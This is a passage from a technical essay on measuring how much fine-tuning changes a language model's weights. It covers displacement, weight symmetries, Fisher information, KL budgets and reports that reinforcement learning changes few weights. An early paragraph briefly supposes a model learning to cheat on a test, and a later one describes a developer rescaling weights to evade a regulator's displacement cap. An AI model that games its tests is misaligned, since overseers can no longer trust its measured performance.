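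A developer can avoid this problem by adding up the length of each step during training, which requires no extra checkpoints. But under Adam, a typical weight's step stays between about 0.23 and 1 times the learning rate, so the total provides little information beyond the summed learning rate, and most of the new information comes from the displacement.

A high ratio shows that the path was winding, but not why. A model might learn to cheat on a test and then unlearn the habit after the developer fixes the test. Both movements would add to the path length, but the same amount of random jitter would add just as much.

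A straighter path is not necessarily better either. In *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier called ResNet50 for 90 passes through its data. Soon after the start, the angle between the weights' movements in consecutive passes exceeded 90 degrees, so each pass partly undid the one before. When they switched off momentum and weight decay, the average cosine similarity between the weight vectors at different checkpoints (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) rose from 0.764 to 0.979, but accuracy fell from about 76% to 69%.

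There is some evidence that the path a network takes during training matters as well as how far it ends up from its starting point. In small networks, Krishnagopal found that tortuosity, or how winding the path is, predicted how much a network's internal representations would drift under further training, while displacement did not. However, both measures used distances between summaries of the network's internal activations, so the result may not hold for distances between weights.

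### Measured distances in language models

Recent measurements use different norms, so most cannot be compared directly. Qi and colleagues examined 12 families of models, each family starting from one pretrained model with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. *Sparse but Critical* compared RL and SFT on two models, with the same amount of data and number of steps. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) compared the change in individual weights after RL on a 14-billion-parameter model with the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor (a block of weights, usually a matrix).

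| Source | Model and training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, heavy SFT on reasoning | relative Frobenius | 0.29 |
| Qi and colleagues | Lighter SFT runs | relative Frobenius | below 0.04 |
| Qi and colleagues | 12 later training stages, mostly RL | Frobenius, as a share of the total update | about 0.004 to 0.17 |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B, RL | $\sigma$ | 0.00143 |
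| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B, SFT | $\sigma$ | 0.00347 |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL | $\sigma$ | 0.00136 |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT | $\sigma$ | 0.00944 |
| *What Broke &amp; Why* | 14B model, RL on all weights | largest change, in standard deviations | below 0.01 |

The last row also implies an upper limit on relative Frobenius displacement, because if no weight moved by more than 1% of its tensor's standard deviation, no tensor's relative displacement can exceed 1%. The relative displacement in the heavy SFT run on Qwen3-8B-Base was at least 29 times as large.

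In both comparisons in *Sparse but Critical*, RL moved the weights less than SFT, by factors of 2.4 and 6.9. The comparisons matched the data and the number of steps, but not necessarily the learning rate. The paper's RL recipe for the 7-billion-parameter model used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and developers often run SFT at ten or more times that rate. Under Adam, a difference that large could account for the whole gap.

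Qi and colleagues found a counterexample in a controlled comparison. An SFT model and a GRPO model that both started from Qwen3-14B had updates that were nearly identical in size and direction. They conclude that the name of the algorithm explains less than the data and the computing time. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also compared versions of Qwen3-14B and found that the total change under RL was slightly smaller than under one kind of SFT and about the same as under another. The two papers may have measured the same models, so their results may not be independent.

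Measured displacement also depends on the starting point. In the 12 later stages that Qi and colleagues measured (some of which used DPO, a method that trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers), the new movement was almost perpendicular to the movement from the earlier SFT. Because perpendicular distances combine by Pythagoras' theorem, even the largest of these stages, at 0.17 of the total, would have increased the distance from the pretrained model by only about 1.5%. A limit on displacement from the pretrained weights would therefore hardly restrict RL that followed a heavy round of SFT. To restrict it, a regulator would have to measure displacement from the weights at the start of RL.

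### Model size and lazy training

Displacement tends to grow with the square root of the number of weights, but correcting for this doesn't make models of different sizes comparable. SmolLM2-360M has fewer weights than Qwen2.5-0.5B, yet its weights moved 43% farther under almost the same training recipe. Relative displacement removes the effect of counting more weights, but a change of a given relative size can still have a larger effect in a wider network.

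Consider a single neuron with $n$ inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. If its weights have random signs and a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, its output has a typical size of 1. Now let training change each weight by $1/n$, in whichever direction raises the output. The $n$ small contributions add up to 1, which is as large as the original output. The change looks very different for different widths:

| Inputs | Typical weight | Change per weight | Relative change | Change in output |
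|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% | 1 |

This works only if the changes line up with the inputs. If the changes had random signs, the output would change by only about 0.1 in the narrow neuron and 0.01 in the wide one. Gradient descent lines them up because the gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, studied the extreme case, in which a network fits its training data while its weights hardly move in relative terms. A linear approximation around the starting weights then describes the network well throughout training:

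$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

They called this lazy training and traced it to how the model's output is scaled. Making a network very wide is one way to produce it. A lazy network learns new ways to combine the features it started with but hardly changes the features themselves. They also found that image networks performed worse when trained this way, so lazy training probably doesn't fully explain how successful networks learn.

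Width makes relative displacement harder to interpret even when fine-tuning is not fully lazy. If a regulator capped relative displacement at 1%, the neuron with 100 inputs could change its output by 0.1 and the neuron with 10,000 inputs could change it by 1. The cap would be ten times looser for the wider neuron, even without counting the symmetries that let different weights compute the same function.

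### Distance from initialization and generalization

Researchers studied displacement as a predictor of how well a network performs on new data before anyone proposed it as a measure of optimization pressure. Some theories held that a network has less room to memorize its training data if it stays close to its initial weights. These theories predicted that networks that move farther would have a larger generalization gap, which is the error rate on new data minus the error rate on the training data.

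In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on 2,187 small image classifiers. They varied seven settings, including learning rate, depth and batch size, and trained every network to about the same loss. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how closely the networks' ranking by distance matched their ranking by the gap. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, −1 perfect reversal, and 0 no relationship.

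For the Frobenius distance from initialization, $\tau$ was −0.263, so networks that moved farther tended to generalize slightly better. When the networks differed in only one setting at a time, the average $\tau$ was −0.341. The correlation was still negative among networks trained without weight decay, so weight decay alone does not explain it.

The results for individual settings suggest a different conclusion. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, $\tau$ was −0.718, and higher learning rates usually gave smaller generalization gaps. The higher rates probably moved the weights farther and also improved generalization, without the distance causing the improvement. Among networks that differed only in depth, $\tau$ was positive, at 0.526. Because the sign depends on which setting changes, distance would be a poor basis for comparing training runs.

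Jiang and colleagues had more success with measures of sharpness, which are based on how much the weights can be disturbed before the training error rises past a threshold. The best of these had a $\tau$ of 0.484. Such measures depend on how far the weights move and how that movement affects the network.

Later work partly supports the older intuition. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka, 2021) found that networks learning more complex functions, whose outputs change more sharply with their inputs, follow longer paths and often end up farther from initialization. Its theorem on path length divides each step by the learning rate and by a measure of the network's current error. This removes the direct effect of the learning rate, which probably distorted the comparison in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. But the theorem covers only the biases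 of the first layer (constants added to its outputs) under plain stochastic gradient descent, so it does not establish a similar relationship for all the weights in a language model trained with Adam.

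## Why equal distances in weight space have unequal effects

Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that computes

$$f(x) = a\,b\,x$$

If a model multiplies its input by two weights that both start at 1, its output equals its input. Moving the weights to (10, 0.1) covers a distance of about 9 but leaves the output unchanged, because their product is still 1. Moving them only 0.1, to (1.1, 1), raises every output by 10%.

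Large networks contain many weights that trade off exactly like this. Even without these exact trade-offs, displacement would be a poor guide to behaviour, because a tiny step in some directions changes the output a great deal, while a long step in others barely changes it.

### Weight symmetries in real networks

A symmetry is a transformation of the weights that leaves the model's function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the known symmetries of common network components. The one closest to the toy model is the rescaling of adjacent layers. With ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, each unit can be rescaled independently by its own factor.

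Most current language models use smoother activation functions, for which this doesn't work exactly. But many of them, including Llama and Qwen models, multiply each activation by the output of a second, linear projection. Scaling up that projection and scaling down the next layer's weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged.

Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the output unchanged. If all the units are shuffled this way and their weights are unrelated, the squared distance between the original and shuffled matrices is about twice the squared size of the original, so the relative displacement is about 1.41. That is almost five times the 0.29 that Qi and colleagues measured for heavy SFT.

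Attention layers have larger families of symmetries. Each attention head uses a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$ to decide which tokens to draw information from, and a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$ to transfer that information. Only the products of these pairs affect the result, so any invertible matrix $g$ can go in between:

$$(W_Q\, g^{-1})(W_K\, g^{\top})^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top} \qquad (W_V\, g^{-1})(g\, W_O) = W_V W_O$$

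For a head with 128 dimensions, $g$ has $128^2$, or 16,384, free entries. In a model of width 4,096, the head's value and output matrices together hold about a million weights, so about 1.6% of the directions in which they can move have no effect. The query–key family is smaller in many current models because they rotate queries and keys by token position, and $g$ has to be compatible with those rotations. These position rotations don't affect the value–output family, which *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) used to rotate a layer of a Qwen model before RL without changing the model's outputs.

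The final layer has a symmetry too. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same vector to every token's row of weights shifts all the scores equally, so it can change every weight in the layer without changing the probabilities.

No one has a complete list of symmetries for ReLU networks. If a unit never activates, for example, its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the network's output.

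### From flatness to displacement

Researchers first confronted this problem when studying flat minima of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Many believed that networks that end training near flat minima generalize better than those near sharp ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu et al., 2017) showed that rescaling the weights can make the same function look flat or sharp.

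To reproduce the argument in the toy model, suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, so every pair of weights with a product of 1 is a perfect solution. The largest curvature at such a point is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). A change of length 0.1 can raise the loss by at most about 0.01 at the first point, but by about 0.5 at the second, where it can reduce $b$ to zero. Both points give the same function, so they must generalize equally well.

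Dinh and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in ReLU networks. For any minimum with nonzero curvature, there is an equivalent set of weights with arbitrarily large curvature. If flatness is instead measured by the volume of the surrounding region in which the loss stays low, every minimum is infinitely flat.

They also argued more generally, without relying on symmetries, that the choice of coordinates for the weights is arbitrary and that a different choice changes the shape of the loss surface. For example, moving $a$ from 10 to 11 covers ten times the distance of moving it from 1 to 1.1, but the two distances would be equal if we recorded the logarithm of $a$ instead.

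Displacement has the same problem because flatness is defined in terms of distance. If a training run takes the toy model from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), the displacement is 0.1. The same change in the function has a displacement of 1 if the run goes from (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.1), and 0.01 if it goes from (0.1, 10) to (0.11, 10). The model's behaviour changes identically in all three cases, so it gives no basis for treating one of these distances as the right one.

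The argument is about what is possible, and ordinary training might never produce such lopsided weights. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still treats the result as a serious challenge to the idea that flatness explains generalization. But sharpness predicted generalization moderately well among the image classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained, even though a developer could have rescaled any of them.

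### Which measures survive which transformations

A transformation can apply to both the starting and the final weights, which amounts to describing the same run in different coordinates, or to the final weights alone. The table shows how each case affects the measures.

| Measure | Same permutation at both ends | Same rescaling at both ends | Same rotation at both ends | Any of these at the end only |
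|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement (Frobenius) | unchanged | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Displacement (L1) | unchanged | changes | changes | changes |
| Path length (Frobenius) | unchanged | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Update sparsity | unchanged | unchanged | changes | changes |
| Update rank | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| KL divergence | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

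For path length, "both ends" means every checkpoint along the way.

Rescaling the weights doesn't change sparsity, apart from rounding, because a weight that training left unchanged is still unchanged when both the original and fine-tuned weights are multiplied by ten. Rotating the coordinates can change it, however. Suppose that training changes the first of two weights by 0.1 and leaves the second alone, so sparsity is 50%. After a 45-degree rotation, each weight has changed by about 0.07 and sparsity is zero, though the Frobenius displacement is still 0.1. The fraction of weights that changed therefore depends on the coordinates in which the model is stored.

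Rank is the most robust of the weight measures, because multiplying an update by any invertible matrix preserves its exact rank, though estimates that ignore small components can still change. But when a transformation that preserves the model's behaviour is applied to the final weights alone, only KL divergence is sure to stay the same. For example, swapping two units after training can raise the displacement and rank and lower the sparsity.

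### Does ordinary training use these freedoms?

A good reply to all this is that a real run starts from one particular set of weights, and the optimizer works in one fixed set of coordinates, with no permutation of the units during training. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) also points out that permutations are discrete, so they don't create directions along which training could gradually drift.

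Rescalings and rotations create such directions, but plain gradient descent does not tend to follow them. The loss is constant along a symmetry direction, so the gradient has no component along it. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) checked this in a small attention model. The gradient's component along the shared rotation of queries and keys was $2.7 \times 10^{-16}$, zero apart from rounding error, compared with 0.35 for random matrices.

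If the steps are infinitely small, the toy model can never get from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). Write $L'$ for the slope of the loss with respect to the product $ab$. The weights then move at rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -L'\,b \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -L'\,a$$

so $a^2 - b^2$ changes at a rate of $-2L'ab + 2L'ab = 0$. It is zero at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). If the loss favours a product of 1.1, the weights go to about (1.049, 1.049), a distance of 0.069, which is the shortest route to any pair with that product.

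The reply is weaker for larger networks. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) examines a network that multiplies its input by two 2×2 matrices. It has four independent symmetry directions but only three conserved quantities, because one direction, a rotation, has no conservation law. With changing data, a series of steps that are each perpendicular to the rotation can add up to a net movement along it, much as a driver can shift a car sideways into the next parking space through a few forward and backward moves.

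Adam breaks the guarantee more directly, because it rescales each weight's step separately. At (2, 0.5), where the product is still 1, plain gradient descent raises the product by moving the weights in the direction (0.5, 2), perpendicular to the symmetry direction (2, −0.5). Adam moves both weights by about the same amount, in the direction (1, 1), so the step's component along the symmetry direction is about 51% of its length. Weight decay also moves the weights along symmetries, since it favours balanced pairs over lopsided ones with the same product.

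Even so, symmetries probably account for little of the displacement in an ordinary fine-tuning run. If each weight can move by only a tenth of its typical size, the weights can't move far along any symmetry. If much of the movement is random noise, that noise should fall into the neutral directions roughly in proportion to their share of all directions, which was 1.6% in the value–output example. The reply therefore mostly holds for comparing checkpoints from one ordinary run.

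Displacement fails as a measure when someone compares different models or has a reason to manipulate it. Suppose a regulator caps displacement, measured from the start of RL. If two weights start at (1, 1), Adam has to move both by 0.049 to bring their product to 1.1, for a displacement of 0.069. If the developer first rescales the weights to (0.1, 10), moving both by 0.0099 is enough, and the displacement is 0.014. From (0.01, 100), the displacement is 0.0014. Rescaling also reduces the summed learning rate, because the developer can take the same number of smaller steps.

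The regulator could catch this trick by measuring distance from the original pretrained weights, since the rescaling itself moves the weights a long way. But that would not catch a developer who had pretrained the model with lopsided weights, because they would not need to rescale them afterward.

### Sensitivity and the Fisher information

Apart from symmetries, the model's output is more sensitive to movement in some directions than in others. The Fisher information matrix, $F$, measures this sensitivity:

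$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\big]$$

The average is over a chosen set of prompts $x$ and over outputs $y$ sampled from the model. A direction has high Fisher information if a small step along it substantially changes the log-probabilities of those outputs.

The link to KL divergence takes only a few lines. For a change $\Delta$ in the weights,

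$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\theta+\Delta}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\theta+\Delta}\big]$$

Expanding the second logarithm around $\theta$ gives

$$\log \pi_{\theta+\Delta} \approx \log \pi_\theta + \Delta^{\top}\nabla \log \pi_\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\big(\nabla^2 \log \pi_\theta\big)\,\Delta$$

The first terms cancel. The middle term averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some of them must lower others by the same total amount. The average of $-\nabla^2 \log \pi_\theta$ is another expression for $F$, which leaves

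$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\, \Delta$$

The approximation's error shrinks with the cube of the step's size. Zhu and colleagues prove the same approximation with the two policies swapped, so the direction of the divergence makes little difference when changes are small.

Consider two weights whose directions have sensitivities of 100 and 0.01, so $F$ is a diagonal matrix with those two entries. A step of 0.1 in the first weight gives a divergence of

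$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$$

nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The same step in the second weight gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.00005$$

nats. The two displacements are equal, but the effects differ by a factor of 10,000. To have as much effect as the first step, a step in the second weight would have to be 10 units long.

This matters because much of the displacement in fine-tuning may be noise. Suppose a model has a million weights, and its sensitivity is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in all the others. A random displacement of length 0.1 spreads over all the directions, whose average sensitivity is about 0.0101, and produces about 0.00005 nats of divergence. If the updates consistently move the weights the same distance in the sensitive direction, the divergence is 0.5 nats.

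Symmetries are the extreme case, with a sensitivity of exactly zero. If the toy model's output has random noise with a variance of 1 and the input is always 1, then at (1, 1)

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sensitivity is 2 when both weights increase together, but zero when one increases and the other decreases, because small steps in that direction leave the product unchanged.

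### Natural gradient and Fisher length

The Fisher information offers a way to define distance by its effect on the model. Dinh and colleagues observe that a developer wants to control how a training step changes the model's behaviour, an idea that goes back to Amari's 1998 work on the natural gradient.

Ordinary gradient descent takes the step that reduces the loss fastest for a fixed distance in the weights. Natural gradient descent takes the step that reduces it fastest for a fixed small KL divergence. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, the solution is

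$$\Delta \propto -F^{-1} g$$

In the example with two weights, suppose the gradient has the same magnitude for both. An ordinary gradient step moves them equally far, but a natural gradient step moves the insensitive weight 10,000 times as far as the sensitive one, because moving it produces so little KL divergence.

For small steps, natural gradient descent changes the function in the same way whichever coordinates describe the weights. A change of coordinates alters both $g$ and $F$, and the two changes cancel in the formula. Symmetries make some sensitivities zero, which leaves $F$ without an inverse. Developers usually add a small constant to every sensitivity to fix this, but that makes the result depend somewhat on the coordinates again. Adam's division by recent gradient sizes resembles a crude natural gradient that treats each weight separately and uses the square root of an approximate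 sensitivity, so its effect on the function does depend on the coordinates.

The same idea gives an alternative to path length. Fisher length adds up the steps of a run, weighting each by the sensitivity of its direction:

$$\sum_{t} \sqrt{\Delta\theta_t^{\top}\, F(\theta_t)\, \Delta\theta_t}$$

Movement along a symmetry adds nothing to the total, and for small steps the total doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. But like path length, it includes movement that the run later reverses.

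The quadratic formula is accurate only for small steps. In the earlier example of a model that goes from 50% to 90% "yes" answers, the KL divergence is 0.51. Applying the formula once to the whole change gives 0.60 if the weight is the log-odds of "yes" and 0.32 if the weight is the probability itself, so the size of the error depends on the coordinates. Fisher length avoids this problem by updating $F$ along the way, and is 0.93 in both cases.

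In a real network, the sensitivities also change during training. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) studies the curvature of the loss, which is closely related to the Fisher information. With a constant learning rate, the curvature tends to rise until it reaches a threshold inversely proportional to the learning rate, and then stays near it. A distance that had little effect early in a run may therefore have a larger effect later.

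### The choice of inputs

Fisher information depends on the prompts used to compute it. In the toy model, it is proportional to the average of $x^2$, so someone who measured it only on inputs of zero would conclude that changing the weights has no effect. Zhao and colleagues describe a less trivial case, in which transformations preserve a network's output on a chosen batch of data but not on other data.

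Kalra and colleagues found that the curvature of the pretraining loss along the direction fine-tuning moved the model was lower when the fine-tuning data included more pretraining text. Learning rates large enough to take the model out of the low-loss region around its pretrained weights improved results on a mathematics benchmark. Smaller rates that kept the model in that region gave better results on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so whether a step counts as large depends on which data the developer cares about.

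KL divergence has the same limitation, so replacing displacement with either quantity means choosing which behaviour to measure. Displacement avoids this choice because it requires no prompts. In principle it includes changes that matter only on inputs nobody has tested, but it does not show how much those changes matter.

### Cost at scale

A model with 7 billion weights has a Fisher matrix with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. Natural gradient methods for large networks have to approximate it, for instance by ignoring interactions between layers.

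Finding the most sensitive directions is difficult even without storing the matrix. Kalra and colleagues report that standard methods for finding the loss's largest curvature can take hundreds of iterations, and that the fast attention code used in modern training often can't compute the necessary second derivatives. Most studies have therefore used networks with around 10 million weights. Zhu and colleagues consider it impractical to measure curvature directly in models that write long chains of reasoning, so they base their claims about curvature in RL on a proxy derived from the structure of the weight matrices.

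Kalra and colleagues propose a substitute that needs less compute, called critical sharpness. They take the direction of the next update and search for the smallest step in that direction that raises the loss. A small step means high curvature. The search takes only five or six evaluations of the loss, and they applied it to models with up to 7 billion parameters. But critical sharpness covers just one direction at a time, and it is based on the loss on a dataset, not the change in the policy.

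A developer who only wants to know how much a finished run changed the policy can estimate the KL divergence directly, given both models and a set of prompts. This is about as easy as estimating $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, the one number the quadratic formula needs, from sampled outputs without building the Fisher matrix $F$. The direct estimate also works for large changes. The Fisher information is more useful for finding out which parts of an update had the most effect.

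### What a KL budget implies about distance

Suppose that a developer limits the KL divergence of a small step to a budget $K$, and that every direction in which the step can move has a sensitivity of at least $\mu$. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta \;\le\; K \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\Delta\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

up to a correction that vanishes as $K$ shrinks. Zhu and colleagues prove this bound as part of their explanation of why RL moves the weights so little. They argue that on-policy RL keeps the divergence small at every step even without an explicit penalty, partly because of the clipping rule that GRPO takes from PPO. Their proof for clipping assumes that it holds every token's probability ratio inside the allowed range. In practice, clipping only removes the incentive to go further, so a ratio can still end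 up outside.

The smaller $\mu$ is, the larger the displacement the bound allows. In the example with two weights, $\mu$ is 0.01, and a budget of 0.5 nats allows a displacement of up to 10. If the step can move along a symmetry, $\mu$ is zero and the bound sets no limit. Zhu and colleagues assume that $\mu$ is positive in the directions that RL uses, but they do not measure it. Adam's noise probably moves the weights in many directions that barely affect the model's output, so in a real model the bound could be too loose to explain anything.

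The bound also covers only one step, while a run takes hundreds or thousands. If each of 400 steps produces a divergence of 0.00001 nats, the quadratic formula gives a total of about 0.004 nats when the steps point in unrelated directions and 1.6 nats when they all point the same way. In one run without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues found that the divergence from the starting model increased steadily throughout training.

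A regulator who caps displacement needs an inequality that goes the other way, from a small distance to a small change in behaviour. That requires the largest sensitivity, $\lambda_{\max}$, in place of the smallest:

$$\mathrm{KL} \lesssim \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

In the example, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 100, so a displacement of 0.1 could produce anything from 0.00005 to 0.5 nats. To guarantee at most 0.005 nats, the regulator would have to cap displacement at 0.01. This cap would also forbid moving the insensitive weight 10 units and then 9.9 units back, even though the net change would produce only 0.00005 nats. To set the cap, the regulator would have to know the largest sensitivity of a model with billions of weights, on every kind of prompt that matters, throughout the run.

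## The finding that reinforcement learning changes few weights

Update sparsity is much easier to compute than a sensitivity. Anyone with the weights from before and after a run can count those that stayed the same, without prompts or gradients. The measure attracted attention when *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that RL changes only 5% to 30% of a language model's weights. The paper calls the changed weights a subnetwork.

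### Counting unchanged weights

Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as the share of weights that training leaves unchanged. A sparse update does not make the model sparse, because the unchanged weights still help compute every output.

In practice, they treated values within $10^{-5}$ of each other as equal. All the models they examined store weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. For weights larger than about 0.002, neighbouring BF16 values are more than $10^{-5}$ apart, so the tolerance makes no difference. For smaller weights, it can cause a changed weight to be counted as unchanged.

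They applied the definition to models that developers had already published, comparing the weights before and after the last stage of training. An appendix repeats most of the measurements with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, which is small enough to count almost every change. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Method | Training data | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-5}$ | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-8}$ |
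|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | own outputs | 86.0% | not reported |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | own outputs | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | own outputs | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | own outputs | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | fixed dataset | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | fixed dataset | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | fixed dataset | 96.0% | 71.8% |
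| Mistral ORPO beta | ORPO | fixed dataset | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral ORPO alpha | ORPO | fixed dataset | 53.2% | 50.4% |

The paper's headline range for update sparsity, 68.5% to 96.0%, covers ten models and excludes Mistral ORPO alpha, which appears only in the appendix. The tolerance makes little difference for some models but a large difference for others. At the stricter setting, PPO changed nearly half the weights of the Math-Shepherd model, which is hard to call a small subnetwork.

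"RL" also has a broader meaning in the paper than usual. Six of the ten models were trained with DPO or its relatives KTO, ORPO and SimPO, which use a fixed dataset of better and worse answers. Only four were trained with methods that sample answers from the current policy and score them. In those four, between 68.5% and 86.0% of the weights were unchanged.

### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

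SFT left only 6.8% to 15.3% of the weights unchanged in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared. The RL results plotted beside these figures match the values for the stricter tolerance, which are in the last column of the table, so that column gives the fairest comparison. For Tülu 3 8B, the SFT stage left 6.8% of the weights unchanged and the DPO stage left 76.0%.

The choice of tolerance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the published models' developers used different data, learning rates and run lengths for each stage, so the comparison is not controlled. The higher learning rates common in SFT could by themselves make more weights change.

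DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides the best evidence that short training does not explain the result. Its developers applied RL directly to a pretrained model, with no SFT stage, for more than 8,000 steps, and 86.0% of the weights still did not change.

In the DPO and PRIME models, nearly every layer and every type of weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except for the normalization layers, whose weights hardly changed. The updates also had nearly full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions.

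### Changes during a PRIME run

Mukherjee and colleagues also looked at 21 checkpoints from a PRIME run of fewer than 400 steps. The share of weights that still matched the starting model fell early and then levelled off near 80%. On average, 7% of the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints.

The weights fell into three groups. About 72% never changed during the run, about 20% ended it at new values, and about 8% changed but returned to their starting values. More than a quarter of the weights that ever changed therefore count as unchanged at the end.

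Even the 72% is an upper limit, since a weight could change and return to its earlier value between two checkpoints. The paper calls these weights "untouched" and treats changing and receiving a non-zero gradient as the same thing. Miahi and Belilovsky contradict this, finding that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at every step. Later re-measurements indicate that much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding in BF16.

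### Retraining only the changed weights

If the unchanged weights play no part in learning, a developer should be able to freeze them and get the same model. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with DPO on a Tülu 3 8B model and with PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The procedure had four steps:

1. Fine-tune all the weights and save the final model.
2. Compare it with the starting model and record which weights changed. This record is the mask.
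3. Return to the starting model and train again with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the mask.
4. Compare the two final models.

With the usual tolerance, the two final models agreed on 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. With a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, they agreed on every weight. The model with frozen weights scored at least as well on every test. With DPO, it averaged 41.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for full fine-tuning. With PRIME, it scored 72.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for full fine-tuning. That difference is only 12 problems, so it may be noise.

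Much of the agreement between the weights is automatic, because weights outside the mask did not change in the full run and could not change in the masked one. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report how many weights were outside the mask, but the published models give a rough idea. If DPO again left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, the masked run trained only 18.6% of them, and the 6.0% that differed between the runs are about a third of those. The same calculation for PRIME gives about 41%.

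The perfect agreement at $10^{-4}$ is also hard to interpret. Both experiments used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so a weight that moves by the full learning rate at each step needs 200 steps in the same direction to travel $10^{-4}$. The fine-tuned models might also have matched the starting models almost everywhere at that tolerance, but the paper does not include that comparison.

A more basic problem is that the mask comes from the end of the full run, so it contains information about what training was going to do. If the weights outside the mask had never moved during the full run, freezing them would change nothing, and the second run would repeat the first apart from randomness in sampling. The experiment mainly shows that the temporary movements of the other weights were not needed, and does not show that only the weights in the mask could have learned the task.

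### Masks chosen before training

To find out whether the particular weights matter, researchers have to choose the mask without seeing the result. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a random 1% of the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using 20 different masks. Nearly all the masks did as well as full RL training or better, although any two had almost no weights in common. Performance held up down to roughly 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%.

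The random masks needed much higher learning rates. Adewuyi and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for full training and $10^{-4}$ for the 1% masks, so each trained weight could move 100 times as far per step. Training also collapsed more often with random masks. The models were small and the runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps, so larger models might behave differently.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, found that the choice of which weights to train matters. Before training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RL on mathematics, they ranked its weights by Fisher information. Training only the top 0.1% gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights did substantially worse.

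The two results may be compatible. A random mask contains few of the most sensitive weights, and a much higher learning rate could compensate by moving the less sensitive ones farther. Either way, a model can learn the task by changing different weights from those that change in an ordinary run.

### Comparison with the lottery ticket hypothesis

Mukherjee and colleagues present their retraining result as going beyond the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed for networks trained from scratch. Under that hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one, the winning ticket, that can match its performance when trained alone. To find a winning ticket, researchers train the full network, delete the least important weights and reset the rest to their initial values, often repeating the process several times.

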